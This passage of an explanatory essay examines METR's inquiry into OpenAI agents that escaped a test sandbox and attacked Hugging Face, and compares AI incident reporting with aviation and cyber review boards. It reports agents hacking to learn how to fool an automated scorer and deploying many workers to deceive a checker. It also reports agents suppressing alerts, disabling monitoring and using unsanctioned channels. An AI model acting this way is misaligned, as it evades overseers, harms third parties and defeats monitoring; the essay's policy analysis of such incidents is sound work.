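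A stricter definition would not have brought the news out sooner. Counting from 20 July, California's deadline would have fallen on 4 August and a 72-hour deadline on 23 July, but OpenAI went public on 21 July, before either deadline. The delay came earlier, because OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert its staff for about a week. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make a company look for incidents, and may even give it a reason not to.

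### What METR could investigate

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, and they agreed terms on 29 July. METR did the work without a fee. The agreement listed seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour.

The agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, whether the agents had hacked other targets, and how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired the damage.

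METR's access improved over time. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler search. To test whether these were enough, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

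The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents either, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

The investigators had AI agents do much of their reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent of the attackers. METR found that this model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. METR did not notice the model lying but said it could not rule it out. An investigator with computing from a second company could at least have compared two models' readings.

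OpenAI's right to redact also limited the evidence readers could see. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, while METR's confidential report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased the rest, and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

METR's main new finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it. They were concerned that the scorer would read their transcripts and detect that they had cheated, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. In July OpenAI had said that the models went to Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. METR found that the agents could already generate the answers within hours of finding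 one another.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If agents are trying to get the answers, a developer can guard the answers better. Agents that assign hundreds of workers to deceive a checker are a problem for every automated monitor the developer relies on.

METR also described the agents' instructions, which told them to use one particular weakness and warned that any other route would fail. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own 37-page report left out the prompt. But the most damaging facts about the company, including that it had missed early warning signs, came only from OpenAI, and METR had no mandate to check them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had not really addressed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

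### What a legal duty would have changed

A duty to report would not have made METR's inquiry unnecessary. METR published a 91-page account, whereas the state would have received a few confidential sentences. The duty would not have made an inquiry more likely either, since the agencies that receive reports cannot order one. Publicity probably mattered more, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI had admitted responsibility eight days before it agreed terms with METR.

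A duty to admit investigators could have produced a better inquiry, because an investigator with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI knew in May, when its agents began using unsanctioned message boards, and looked beyond the dates the company chose. But a compulsory inquiry could be slower. METR published within seven weeks of the attack, while a full official investigation of an air crash often takes a year or more, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model. Staff who expect a lawsuit may also say less than OpenAI's nine researchers did. The actual investigators also needed computing power as well as documents, and OpenAI raised their allowance tenfold so that they could get through the material.

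California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since added legal force to the scrutiny of OpenAI. His office served the company with a subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. His office claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

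OpenAI says in its defence that other laboratories have the same problem and that it has been open about its own. It lists the publication of independent reports among its efforts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This defence is partly fair, but Bonta's central complaint is that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and METR had agreed not to examine those safeguards. A company can cite an independent inquiry as a sign of good faith even when the inquiry did not cover the question in dispute.

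### Three official investigators

The United States has tried several ways of learning from failures in aviation and computer security. The best known is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every civil air accident in the country. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 because the board often has to criticise the department's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board has about 400 staff and can subpoena evidence. The airline and aircraft manufacturer supply experts, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. It cannot issue rules or fines, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it safer for companies to cooperate.

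The board's members have more formal protection from removal than most officials. Their statute allows a president to dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, without publicly citing any of these grounds, and Brown sued.

The board mostly investigates accidents, while a second system collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline. The FAA set up a reporting scheme, found that pilots did not trust their regulator with reports of their own mistakes, and in 1976 handed the job to NASA. NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details before the reports go into a public database. The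 FAA, which pays for most of the system, promises not to punish pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. Aviation workers now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

In computer security, President Biden established the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. Its members came from government and technology companies, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Still, in 2024 it found that a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a mistaken account of the cause and corrected it only after repeated questions from the board. But the board never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, its first assignment under Biden's order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory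 committees, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

| | Who pays | How it gets evidence | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation safety board | Congress | Subpoena, with help from the companies | Congress; a president can try to remove members |
| NASA's reporting system | Mostly the aviation regulator | People volunteer it in return for protection | The two agencies |
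| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security | Companies volunteer it | Homeland Security, which did |
| METR at OpenAI | Donors, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI supplies it | OpenAI |

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no legal powers and still embarrassed Microsoft, so these bodies did not need such powers to be frank. Legal powers did affect how long a body could last. The transportation board has its own statute and budget, so closing it would take an act of Congress, while a single department could dismiss all the cyber board's members in a day. NASA's system shows that independence need not depend on who pays, if the payer cannot see who said what.

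In August, METR had access similar to the cyber board's but was in a weaker position to publish. However, no government can dismiss METR, and METR could refuse a second investigation if the terms were worse. To get the advantages of both arrangements, a state could appoint an investigator by statute and leave private groups free to publish their own findings.

NASA's system would be harder to copy. It receives 100,000 reports a year, so a reader cannot guess which crew wrote one of them. There are only about six frontier developers, so almost any detailed account of an incident would identify the company. Unlike flight crews, AI researchers also fear their employer more than a regulator. The Illinois bill's whistleblower rules protect only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only if they reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a breach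 of the act. An engineer who notices agents leaving each other odd messages might meet neither condition.

### Do official reports feed outside watchdogs or starve them?

In aviation, official investigations have supplied outsiders with information. The transportation board opens its evidence files to the public, and the Aviation Safety Network, which an enthusiast started in 1996, has built a free worldwide database of accidents partly from official findings. The state AI laws offer no equivalent, because a watchdog cannot learn much from a yearly summary without names.

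SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework is the part of the law that has helped a watchdog so far. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promises because the promises were public. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law's minimum was little more than adopting a voluntary plan and being honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

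Companies kept disclosing incidents voluntarily in SB 53's first year, despite the other side's fear that they would do no more than the law required. In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to a model escaping its test environment. Meta and Anthropic disclosed further breakouts within days of OpenAI's, though California's law required none of these disclosures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

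This is weak evidence that the law is harmless, because the attack would probably have produced a wave of disclosures with or without the law. It is also weak evidence that companies are open about incidents, because outsiders couldn't tell a company that withheld an incident from one that had none to disclose. The complaint against OpenAI suggests that the public had heard about only some of the incidents.

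Lawsuits may do more than reporting duties to make companies secretive. Bonta's complaint quotes OpenAI's October disclosure against it, as well as the company's research paper from a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. It also accuses the company of a lack of transparency. Both points may be justified, but a rival's lawyers could conclude that publishing cost OpenAI more than withholding information did. Legislators could reduce that risk by limiting the use of companies' voluntary safety reports in lawsuits, much as the law already keeps the transportation board's own reports out of damages suits. Such a limit would also take useful evidence away from victims, so it should probably cover only what a company tells investigators, not the underlying facts.

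Nobody outside the state government yet knows how many incidents developers have reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, calls SB 53 a critical first step but concludes that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state is hiring from the small group of independent researchers who study these risks.

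The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. OpenAI is said to have described more than 80 cases to the Attorney General, so a total near zero would suggest that the legal definition covers very little, although some of those cases may date from before the law. A large total would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect more accidents or more honest reporting by companies. The summary would be much more useful to outsiders if the state also published how many reports came from people other than developers and how many incidents an independent investigator had examined.
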